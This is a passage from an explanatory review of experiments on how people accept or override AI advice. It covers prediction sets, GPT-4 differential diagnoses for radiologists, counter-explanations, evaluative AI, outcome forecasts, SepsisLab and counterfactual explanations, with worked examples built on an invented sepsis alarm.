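In tests on the same kind of distorted photographs, every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and the settings with the highest accuracy exceeded the 1% limit. A designer who wants to protect people from losing correct answers they would have given on their own must accept a smaller average improvement. For example, if the strict system raises accuracy from 76% to 86% with 3% harm, it corrects 13 of every 100 answers and makes 3 correct ones wrong. That is worthwhile if all mistakes are equally bad, as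 this measure assumes, but it could do far more harm than good if the 3 new mistakes are missed cancers and the 13 corrections concern minor rashes.

These photographs are also close to the best case for restricting people, because the participants had no special skill and knew nothing about the images that the model did not. In a clinic, a strict system would discard whatever the doctor had learned from examining the patient. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recommend testing with domain experts but note that this would be expensive, since their study without experts cost £7,150.

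### How should a person use a set?

Hullman and colleagues' more basic objection is that nobody has defined the best way to use a prediction set. If a doctor has a well-calibrated probability and no other information, the override rule gives the right decision for any pair of losses. But a prediction set doesn't include each item's probability. With the threshold from the worked example, probabilities of 0.78 and 0.21 give the same two-item list as probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, although a doctor might well treat those two patients differently.

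One of their examples shows how much such a list leaves open. Suppose half of all patients have disease A, a third have B and a sixth have C. A method with a 5% error rate produces a list containing B and C. Missing C is 1.5 times as bad as missing B, and the doctor can treat only one disease.

| How the doctor uses the list | Chance of A, B and C | Treats |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the list 95% and divides it by how common each disease is | 5%, 63%, 32% | B |
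| Considers only the listed diseases, as equally likely | 0%, 50%, 50% | C |
| Avoids the worst outcome among the listed diseases | Not used | C |

Each of these is a reasonable way to use a list, but they lead to different treatments. The doctor in the top row also wrongly applies the 95% to this particular list. A doctor with records of how earlier patients with the list "B or C" turned out could do better than all three, but would be relying on the records rather than the guarantee.

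Hullman and colleagues identify one case where the best choice is clear. They cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that someone who knows only the set and wants the best protection against bad outcomes should choose the action with the least bad worst case across the answers in the set. This rule suits some medical decisions but would be expensive as a general policy, because a doctor who followed it would order a cancer work-up whenever cancer was in the set, however unlikely it was.

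The objection is a good reason to show probabilities next to the items when the developer can calibrate them well. That isn't always possible, because calibrating probabilities across many categories takes a lot of data, while conformal prediction works with whatever scores the model produces. Hullman and colleagues also concede that having a well-defined best use doesn't guarantee that people will find it. The radiologists who saw CheXpert's probabilities combined them badly with their own judgment, even though Bayes' rule gives the exact method.

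In an image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues cite, some participants reported deciding on an answer first and then checking whether it was in the set, while others reported reading the set first and considering only those options. These habits could affect overreliance quite differently, because someone who already has an answer can notice that the set lacks it, while someone who starts from the set may never think of anything else. Experiments could compare the two by controlling when the set appears.

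There is some evidence that lists can help clinicians. Straitouri and colleagues mention a study in which physicians and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases with a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions. That figure doesn't separate the benefit of a list from the benefit of having any AI help.

Clinicians in interviews cited by Hullman and colleagues described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Ruling out a condition with an ordinary conformal set is risky, because the sets can have good coverage on average and still miss a rare disease every time. A developer who expects doctors to use sets to rule out dangerous conditions should calibrate separately for each one, as Olsson and colleagues did for benign tissue and cancer. At an error rate of 1%, that requires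 at least 99 confirmed cases of each condition, which for a rare disease may be more than a hospital has ever had.

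## Alternative diagnoses, opposing arguments and forecasts of other choices

A prediction set lists the answers that remain possible but gives no reasons for them. A doctor who suspects that a model's diagnosis of pneumonia is wrong may want more help. The system could offer alternatives the doctor could switch to, with reasons, such as a blood clot in the lung because the breathlessness came on suddenly. It could give reasons why its own diagnosis may be wrong, such as the lack of a fever, which the doctor could then check. Or it could forecast the results of each choice, such as how the patient would probably fare with and without antibiotics. A forecast shows how much the decision matters, but it doesn't directly show whether the diagnosis is right.

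In most of these systems, the model that makes the recommendation also produces the alternatives, opposing arguments or forecasts that people would use to question it. A model that has misread a scan may therefore get the alternative diagnoses wrong too.

### A differential diagnosis against step-by-step reasoning

Doctors learn to write a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether it helps when a language model writes the list. They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their answers instead of choosing from options. A control group of 24 had no help, and the others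 saw text from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- *Standard output* (24 radiologists) was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- The differential diagnosis (30 radiologists) listed five conditions, the likeliest first, each with a short justification.
- *Chain of thought* (23 radiologists) was step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the text. They counted a radiologist as following the differential diagnosis if the radiologist gave the first condition on the list.

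| Format | GPT-4 correct | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses | Accuracy compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

The table gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues report separate rates for diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists shown the differential diagnosis followed GPT-4's wrong advice more than twice as often as those shown step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table imply a d′ of 1.8 to 2.1 for step-by-step reasoning, 1.4 to 2.0 for the standard output, and −0.2 to 0.8 for the differential diagnosis.

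This is a poor result for a format that doctors use to avoid errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. That could explain mistakes in the four cases where the list left out the right diagnosis. In three other cases, the right diagnosis was listed but not first, and radiologists may have taken the order as a recommendation.

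Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped physicians find GPT-4's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning (30%) as when they saw the standard output with almost no explanation (25% to 31%). The reasoning group did better because GPT-4 gave them more correct diagnoses and they followed those more often. When the diagnosis was correct but the reasoning contained mistakes, radiologists still followed the diagnosis 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the steps, they should have followed it less often when the reasoning contained mistakes.

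The comparison between formats is also weakened because the three prompts led GPT-4 to different diagnoses. It was wrong in five cases with the standard output, seven with the differential diagnosis and four with step-by-step reasoning, so the groups were not judging the same errors. Step-by-step reasoning still did best after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 96% with the differential diagnosis, 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 90% with the standard output and 78% with no help. These percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases, and they are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them. The differential diagnosis therefore seems harmless when the model is right. To find out what it does when the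 model is wrong, researchers would have to present the same wrong diagnosis in every format.

### Reasons against the recommendation

A *counter-explanation* gives reasons why the model's answer might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether counter-explanations work better if people see them only when they trust the system too much.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. They gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, gave a final answer and then learned which answer was correct. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. In both settings, the AI's confidence scores were well calibrated and it was right 71% of the time. In a third setting, laypeople worked with an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time. Each group had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

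Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every problem, and counted a rating above 8 as high trust for the next problem. The ratings predicted behaviour. Without explanations, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

GPT-4o wrote the counter-explanations. Each gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be incorrect, without rejecting it. For a diagnosis of bronchitis, the text would support the diagnosis, then add "but it is possible that" and a reason for doubt. Many also named another possibility or described circumstances in which the answer would be wrong.

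When participants saw counter-explanations only while their trust was high, their overreliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23% across the three settings, and the accuracy of their final decisions rose by 8% to 20%. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by more, 19% to 36%, so participants in at least one setting must also have rejected correct advice less often. That would mean they got better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more doubtful overall.

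Showing counter-explanations on every problem helped less. With the overconfident AI, decisions at high trust were worse with them than without any counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people read them less closely when they always appear. Explanations that supported the AI's answer followed the same pattern. They reduced underreliance when participants saw them only at low trust (a rating below 5), but doctors who saw them on every problem became less accurate.

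A further test used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 laypeople in each group. The system had the model answer each science question ten times and recommended the most common answer. At high trust, it showed the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one. At low trust, it showed reasoning for the recommended answer. Overreliance at high trust was 42% with this system and 56% without it, and underreliance at low trust was 44% with it and 65% without it. Whether a counter-explanation appeared was itself informative, because none could appear when the model gave the same answer all ten times.

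These results are promising, but counter-explanations may change how much people trust the AI, so the high-trust moments in different groups may involve different kinds of people and problems. The improvements were smaller across all the problems where participants initially disagreed with the AI. Some of the effect may also come from slowing people down, since a forced ten-second pause alone improved decisions on the science questions when trust was high.

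The method is also hard to use outside an experiment. Participants found out after every problem whether the AI had been right, which doctors often don't learn for weeks, if at all. Asking for a trust rating after every patient would be tedious, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not replace the ratings with estimates based on behaviour. The best of their five estimation methods had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, and none scored above 0.5 out of 1 at identifying moments of high trust. They also note that high trust is less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the person.

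### Arguments for both sides of a claim

A system can also argue both for and against a claim without giving a verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 80 online workers, 16 in each of five groups. Each worker judged whether 20 difficult claims, which other people had written to fool readers, were true or false. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was given ten Wikipedia passages about each claim. For one group, it wrote a verdict with an explanation, and the verdict was right for 78% of the claims. For another, it wrote one argument that the claim was true and one that it was false.

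| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| The Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |

In calculating d′, a decision counts as following ChatGPT if it matches ChatGPT's verdict, even in groups that never saw the verdict. The two-sided arguments greatly reduced overreliance, but people also got many more cases wrong when ChatGPT was right. Because d′ hardly changed, the main effect was that people agreed with ChatGPT less often whether it was right or wrong, with little change in how well they told the two apart.

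The participants' comments help explain why. In 42% of cases, people who saw both arguments said they had gone with the stronger one. But ChatGPT could argue convincingly for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when arguing for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. A reader who has both arguments but no source can't tell which ranking is right.

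In another 27% of cases, participants said both arguments led to the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, which was a useful clue that the side was wrong. Newer models are probably better at arguing for false claims, so this clue may have become rarer.

People shown the Wikipedia passages had the highest d′, though Si and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between them and the group shown two-sided arguments. Participants with the passages spent 2.5 minutes on each claim, compared with one minute for those who read a single explanation.

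### Evidence for each answer and no recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that systems that support important decisions should usually stop giving recommendations. Miller compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Only three of more than 100 people at one of Miller's talks preferred Bluster, but people may prefer an adviser who doesn't improve their decisions.

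Miller calls the proposal *evaluative AI*. The system may rule out unlikely answers, but the person chooses which of the others to examine. In a mock-up for skin lesions, the system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for and against the other two diagnoses.

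The argument for this design is that it fits how experts think. According to research that Miller cites, experts use intuition to pick a few likely answers and then look for evidence for and against each. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. An ordinary explanation gives little help in finding such evidence, because it gives reasons for the recommendation.

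Miller also warns that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several answers takes more effort than accepting one. Evaluative AI is therefore meant for decisions that are fairly important, don't come up often and leave time to think.

### The first tests of evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates the *weight of evidence*. For a possible answer h and a fact x about the case, this is

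log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)].

If 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20% of other houses, being old has a positive weight of log(3), or about 1.1, in favour of a low price. A negative weight would count against it. If a third of all houses have a low price, learning that a house is old triples the odds of a low price from 1:2 to 3:2, which raises the probability from 33% to 60%. The system adds the weights for all the facts, which assumes that the facts are independent of each other once the price is known.

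In the main experiment, 302 laypeople judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation. The model was wrong about half of the houses. For the two groups without a recommendation, "followed" in this table means that a person's answer matched the model's.

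| What participants saw | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.28 |
| Only the evidence for the model's answer | 59% | 54% | 0.12 |
| Evidence for all three answers | 76% | 53% | 0.61 |

Unlike Si's two-sided arguments, the evidence for all three answers improved discrimination. It cut overreliance by 21 percentage points but raised underreliance by 7. People who saw it also estimated the probabilities of the three prices more accurately and took no longer than the other groups, about 18 minutes in total.

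In a second experiment, 95 people explained their answers in writing. Their comments suggest that the display helped partly by showing when the model was uncertain. When two prices had similar amounts of evidence, people noticed this uncertainty and used their own judgment. The group given a recommendation saw no confidence score, so adding one might have helped just as much as the display.

The evidence was much less useful when the model was confident and wrong. For one high-priced house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and every participant chose medium. Le and colleagues call this *deceptive evidence* and describe it as an unsolved problem.

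A second test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), was less encouraging. In it, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. They could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates. The model was right about three quarters of the time.

The table shows the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

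| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

People with evaluative AI had the worst average score, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. They took significantly longer than people with only a recommendation. Only 63% of them opened the evidence for every individual, so Miller was right to worry that people might ignore it. When they described how they had made their estimates, they mentioned 1.6 facts on average, compared with 3.1 among people without AI, so they may have relied on the system for some of their reasoning.

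Kornowicz did not report results separately for right and wrong predictions, so the experiment can't show whether evaluative AI reduced overreliance while increasing underreliance. Four estimates per person are also too few to measure anyone's accuracy well. The two tests differ in other ways that could explain the results. Le's model was wrong twice as often, which makes a display that encourages independence look better. Le's participants also didn't have to click a button for each piece of evidence.

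Both tests used laypeople, although Miller's proposal is mainly for experts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) turns the skin-lesion idea into a working tool that finds evidence for and against each diagnosis in an image. Kornowicz notes that nobody had yet tested it on users.

### Judicial protocols

In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe an approach in which the clinician decides, like a judge, between two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification that may be wrong. One system presents both diagnoses in the *Alternative* version, while in the *Antagonist* version two separate systems each argue for one. The second version might make the disagreement feel more real, even if the arguments are equally good.

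Their 2025 paper describes an experiment with medical students and clinicians in Milan. Data collection was still under way when the paper appeared. Participants diagnose five cases with a single recommendation and its explanation, then five with one of the judicial versions. The researchers record accuracy, confidence and how useful participants find the system. They also developed a 22-statement questionnaire on whether participants felt steered by the system, saw the decision as their own and felt responsible for it.

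This last measure reflects a different aim from that of most experiments on overriding. Fregosi and colleagues worry that clinicians who get used to accepting recommendations will lose skill and feel less responsible, even if their accuracy is good in the short term. A design that reduces those risks could be worth having even if it doesn't help clinicians tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

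Everyone uses the single recommendation first, so practice or tiredness could explain any difference in the second half, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison between the Alternative and Antagonist versions is safer because the study assigns people to them at random. Si's results also suggest a problem with the idea itself, because choosing between two persuasive arguments only helps if the clinician knows something that shows which one is wrong.

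### Losing or delaying good advice

The main objection to all these designs is that they also make people doubt correct advice. Only two of the experiments have the figures needed to calculate how often the model must be wrong for the design to be worthwhile.

| Change | Less wrong advice followed | Less right advice followed | Better if advice is wrong more often than | Same, if following wrong advice is nine times as bad |
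|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both sides instead of one explanation (Si and colleagues) | 21 points | 14 points | 40% | 7% |
| Evidence for every answer instead of a recommendation (Le and colleagues) | 21 points | 7 points | 24% | 3% |

The second row is somewhat too favourable, because people who rejected a wrong price band could choose another wrong one. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate model.

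If following wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, a model that is right 90% of the time should give only its recommendation, which fits the news-sorting experiment by Ma and colleagues. With good models, these designs therefore make sense only when following wrong advice is much worse, as with advice to leave a suspicious mole alone.

Evaluative AI added no time in Le's experiment and about ten seconds per estimate in Kornowicz's. Ten seconds hardly matters for a cancer diagnosis, but it would add up for someone who screens hundreds of images a day. Showing the opposing reasons only in selected cases would reduce the delay, if the system can identify those cases.

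### Forecasts of what each choice would lead to

Some systems predict the result of each option and recommend the option with the best predicted result. A lending system might forecast a profit of $400 from granting a loan and nothing from refusing it. Developers train these systems on past cases that record the facts, the decision and the outcome. This is difficult because each case shows only the outcome of the decision that was made, not what would have happened after the other one.

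*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested such forecasts and measured overrides in a pilot study with 121 laypeople. Participants decided whether to grant 12 loans based on real applications. They all saw a recommendation for each loan, and four of the recommendations were wrong. One group also saw the forecast profit or loss for each option, and another saw a feature-importance explanation.

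| Explanation | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 38% | 0.53 |
| Forecast for each option | 84% | 29% | 0.43 |
| Feature importance | 82% | 38% | 0.58 |

The forecasts seem to have made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy was 66% to 67% in all three groups. The study was small, and the differences in overriding could be due to chance, as Jakubik and colleagues say.

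Forecasts of a loss accounted for most of the increase in how often people followed the advice. People followed it 81% of the time when they saw a negative forecast, compared with 71% on the same loans without an explanation, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Jakubik and colleagues had expected loss forecasts to have a stronger effect because prospect theory holds that people feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size.

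Forecasts like these are likely to be bad at exposing errors because the system recommends the option with the best forecast, so the forecasts always support the recommendation. If the model wrongly predicts that a borrower will default, it will recommend refusing the loan and forecast a loss from lending that seems to justify the refusal. A person could still learn from the size of the gap between forecasts, since $10 against $0 suggests a close choice and $400 against $0 does not. They could also reject a forecast that conflicts with what they know about lending, but the study did not require participants to have any lending experience.

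### SepsisLab and the choice of a further test

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) presents SepsisLab, a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers first studied how clinicians used an existing sepsis prediction system in their daily work. SepsisLab estimates a patient's chance of having sepsis now and of developing it in the near future, and shows a range of uncertainty around each estimate. It also suggests which missing laboratory tests would most reduce the uncertainty.

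Unlike the forecasts in the loan experiment, its forecasts project the patient's condition over time instead of comparing the results of different treatments. A clinician who doubts an alert can see whether the risk is likely to rise and how uncertain the forecast is, and can then order a test. The test result is new information about the patient, so it can contradict the model in a way that an argument written by the model usually can't.

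A test is most useful if it could change the decision. Suppose a doctor would start treatment whenever the chance of sepsis is above 25%, and the current estimate is 30%. A test that would move the estimate to either 60% or 10% is worth considering, because the doctor would wait if the result were 10%. If a test would move it to either 35% or 28%, the doctor would start treatment either way. The amount a test reduces uncertainty is a reasonable guide to its value, but a system could choose tests better if it also took the doctor's threshold into account.

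The follow-up evaluation of SepsisLab found that clinicians liked the design and thought it made for better teamwork than the existing approach. These opinions do not show how often clinicians overrode right and wrong predictions. An experiment could measure override rates by using patients whose diagnosis is already known and giving some clinicians only the risk estimate and others the suggested tests as well. It would also need to record unnecessary tests and treatment delays, since waiting for a test result when the alert is right may delay treatment the patient urgently needs.

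## How counterfactual explanations are computed and what they can reveal

SepsisLab suggests new tests, while a counterfactual explanation uses only the measurements a model already has. For example, a sepsis alarm could come with the message "with a lactate of 2 or lower, there would be no alarm". Lactate builds up in the blood when the body is under severe stress, but a badly handled sample can give a falsely high reading. A clinician who suspects this has good reason to repeat the test before treating the patient.

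Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations to help people affected by automated decisions, such as rejected loan applicants. The explanations were meant to help them understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. Deciding whether to override an alarm is most like contesting a decision, because both involve finding out whether an existing output is wrong. But Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that research on getting a better result next time, which they call recourse, is more established. Some refinements from recourse research also help a clinician look for errors, while others make that harder.

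### A sepsis alarm with two inputs

An invented model calculates

log-odds of sepsis = −6 + 0.05 × heart rate + 0.5 × lactate,

with heart rate in beats per minute and lactate in millimoles per litre. It sounds an alarm when the result is above zero, which means a risk above 50%. A patient with a heart rate of 100 and a lactate of 3 gets −6 + 5 + 1.5 = 0.5, or a risk of 62%, so the alarm sounds.

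The alarm would stop if the result fell to zero. This would happen if the lactate were 2 or lower and the heart rate stayed at 100, or if the heart rate were 90 or lower and the lactate stayed at 3. These are two counterfactual explanations of the same alarm.

### Searching for the nearest change

Simple algebra is enough for this model, but a neural network with hundreds of inputs requires a search. Wachter and colleagues use the formula

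**min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).**

- x is the real input, and x′ is the altered input that the search is looking for.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, and y′ is the output that the person asked about. The squared difference is large if the altered input doesn't produce that output.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real and altered inputs.
- λ sets how much it matters to reach the desired output compared with staying close to the real input.

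The search leaves the model unchanged and adjusts x′, usually with the same software that trains neural networks. It then raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's *median absolute deviation*, which is how far a typical case lies from the median, and add up the results. Suppose this deviation is 10 beats per minute for heart rate and 0.5 for lactate among the hospital's patients. Lowering the heart rate by 10 counts as a distance of 1, and lowering lactate by 1 counts as a distance of 2.

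With a target of zero log-odds, a λ of 4 lowers the heart rate only to 95, and the alarm still sounds. A λ of 20 lowers it to 91 and a λ of 100 to 90.2. Raising λ brings the result closer to the threshold but not quite to it, so a developer should set the target slightly beyond the threshold. This shortfall may be why Wachter and colleagues got scores of 0.51 when they asked what would give three women a diabetes risk score of 0.5. One answer was a particular insulin level, and another combined changes in insulin and glucose.

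Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered values. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), Mothilal, Sharma and Tan see this as an advantage over feature-importance explanations, which often come from a simpler model that only approximates the original.

### Few changes and possible values

The choice of distance measure affects how many inputs a counterfactual explanation changes, as the sepsis alarm shows. An explanation that changes forty inputs slightly is of little use to a busy clinician.

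| Altered input | Sum of the scaled changes | Sum of their squares |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate 90, lactate 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Heart rate 92, lactate 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Heart rate 100, lactate 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

All three altered inputs bring the log-odds to zero. The first, which changes only the heart rate, has the smallest simple sum of changes. The second has the smallest sum of squared changes, because squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones. Mothilal and colleagues add a step after the search, in which the software restores slightly changed numerical inputs to their original values one at a time for as long as the output stays flipped.

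The altered values also have to be possible. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals for a neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the first search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned impossible earlier grade averages, such as −1.6. Dividing each change by the input's usual spread kept the grades in a normal range. Developers can also limit each input to its range in the training data and run the search separately for each category.

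Useful counterfactuals are harder to produce for images. A change too small to see can make a network assign an image to a completely different class, because the altered image lies just outside the range of real images. Such a change satisfies the formula for a counterfactual but gives a radiologist nothing to check.

### Several answers instead of one

In the sepsis example, the nearest counterfactual mentions only heart rate. A clinician who sees just that message might check the patient's pulse, find that it is 100 and conclude that the alarm is sound. If the lactate reading is wrong, the explanation has made a false alarm more convincing.

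Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE, avoids this by searching for several different counterfactuals at once. For k altered inputs, it minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the real input − λ₂ × diversity.

The miss is zero once an altered input is safely past the threshold, so more extreme changes don't lower it further. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1 / (1 + the distance between two of the altered inputs). For two altered inputs, this is 1 − 1 / (1 + distance)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are a distance of 1 apart, and close to 1 if they are very different. For the sepsis alarm, a large enough λ₂ would make the search return both the heart rate and the lactate explanations.

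More varied alternatives require larger changes to the inputs. In one test, a model predicted that a 22-year-old woman earned less than $50,000. One of DiCE's alternatives combined a doctorate, self-employment and an age of 34, and another combined a professional degree, marriage and a 57-hour week. Users can specify which inputs DiCE must leave unchanged and how far the others may move.

It is unclear how many counterfactuals people can use. Mothilal and colleagues tested their explanations with a simple program that gives each new case the label of the most similar example it has seen. The program's predictions of the model's output improved quickly with the first few counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues did not test whether people tire of a long list, which they leave to behavioural studies.

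### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual at the edge of the threshold is fragile. A heart rate of 90 stops the sepsis alarm if the lactate is exactly 3, but not if it is 3.1. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, therefore search for a whole region in which every point gives the desired output. For the sepsis alarm, their condition is

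f(x′ + s) ≤ 0 for every error s within a chosen tolerance.

The search finds the nearest point that works for all the errors on its list, then looks for an error that would make that point fail. If it finds one, it adds that error to the list and repeats both steps.

With a tolerance of 5 beats per minute for heart rate and 0.25 for lactate, the nearest centre is a heart rate of 82.5 with a lactate of 3. The explanation would then be that no combination of a heart rate between 77.5 and 87.5 and a lactate between 2.75 and 3.25 sets off the alarm. This allows for measurement error, but the centre is further from the patient's actual values than a heart rate of 90 is. Maragno and colleagues' own example is a loan that the model would approve at any salary from $50,000 to $54,200. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues later compared ranges with single values in an experiment on house prices (*Improving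 Understanding and Trust in AI*, 2026).

### When a counterfactual exposes an error

Suppose the patient's true lactate is 1.5 but the sample gave a false reading of 3. With the correct value, the log-odds are −0.25 and the risk is 44%, so the model would not raise an alarm. The message about a lactate of 2 shows the clinician that the alarm depends on the doubtful reading, which a confidence score of 62% would not show.

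The same method can show that a suspect reading doesn't matter. If the heart rate is 120 and the lactate reading is 3, the log-odds are 1.5, and the lactate would have to be zero to stop the alarm. No living patient has a lactate of zero, so the alarm would sound even if the sample were wrong. Doubt about the sample is therefore not a reason for the clinician to override the alarm.

In both cases, the doubt about the sample has to come from the clinician. Two patients who both have readings of 100 and 3 get the same explanation, even if one patient's reading is false and the other's is correct. A clinician with no reason to doubt either measurement learns little beyond the fact that the case was close to the alarm threshold. Counterfactuals can therefore help people tell wrong predictions from correct ones only when people have information about the inputs that the model lacks.

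Wachter and colleagues describe counterfactual explanations as a way to do a "guided audit" of the data. A bank may hold thousands of records about an applicant, and a counterfactual narrows down which ones are worth checking. Huang and Grote disagree, and call counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding errors in data or computation.

The sepsis alarm supports both views. If a false reading caused the alarm, the patient's true values are a counterfactual, because they would not have set it off. But the search looks for the nearest counterfactual, and the true values may be far away. The true lactate is at a distance of 3 from the false reading, while the heart rate explanation is at a distance of only 1. With two inputs, both explanations are easy to show, but with two hundred, a short list could easily omit the false reading.

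Counterfactuals can also expose a fault in the model. If a *higher* heart rate would stop a sepsis alarm, something probably went wrong in training. In the law school example, the explanations for both black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. DiCE produced a similar explanation for a bail model, in which changing a defendant's race from African-American to Caucasian was enough to reverse the prediction that they would reoffend.

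However, a model can use an input that does not appear in an explanation. The same law school network also used race when it scored the three white students, but none of their counterfactuals included it. Someone who saw only those three explanations might have concluded that the network did not use race.

A counterfactual can't mention a fact that isn't among the model's inputs. The sepsis model has no input for chemotherapy, which weakens the immune system, so its explanations will never include it. Some missing facts are easier to connect to the explanation. Suppose a patient has a heart rate of 80 and a lactate of 2.5, which gives −0.75 and no alarm. The explanation could be that a heart rate above 95 would set off the alarm. The model has no record that the patient takes beta blockers, which slow the heart, but a clinician who remembers this may make the connection and doubt the reassuring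 output.

### Changing the output and changing the patient

The counterfactual about lactate describes how the model's output would change if the lactate value were different. It doesn't mean that lowering the patient's lactate would cure or prevent sepsis. Similarly, a drug that slowed the heart to 90 would stop the alarm without treating the infection.

A counterfactual can also be wrong about how to stop the alarm, because changing one thing in the body often changes others. If treatment lowers the lactate to 2.5 and also slows the heart to 92, the log-odds fall to −0.15 and the alarm stops, although neither value has reached the level given in the explanations. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) warns that actions taken directly from counterfactuals can go wrong in this way, because the search does not account for how inputs affect each other. In one of its examples, the altitude of a rice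 paddy also affects other variables.

When DiCE generated counterfactuals for the income model, Mothilal and colleagues found that more than a third of those that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without making the person older. Among people with advanced degrees, the share was as high as half, often because the counterfactual took a degree away. The researchers filter out such counterfactuals using simple rules about cause and effect.

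The filter makes sense for someone planning what to do next, but it could hide the explanation that exposes an error. If a bank's record lists a doctorate that the applicant doesn't have, the counterfactual with a lower degree shows that the mistake affected the decision. Wachter and colleagues also treat inputs as independent, partly because errors in data often are. For example, a spoiled blood sample changes the lactate reading but not the heart rate. A clinician looking for errors therefore needs to see changes that a faulty record or measurement could plausibly produce, even if they couldn't happen to a patient.

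### Many counterfactuals and many models

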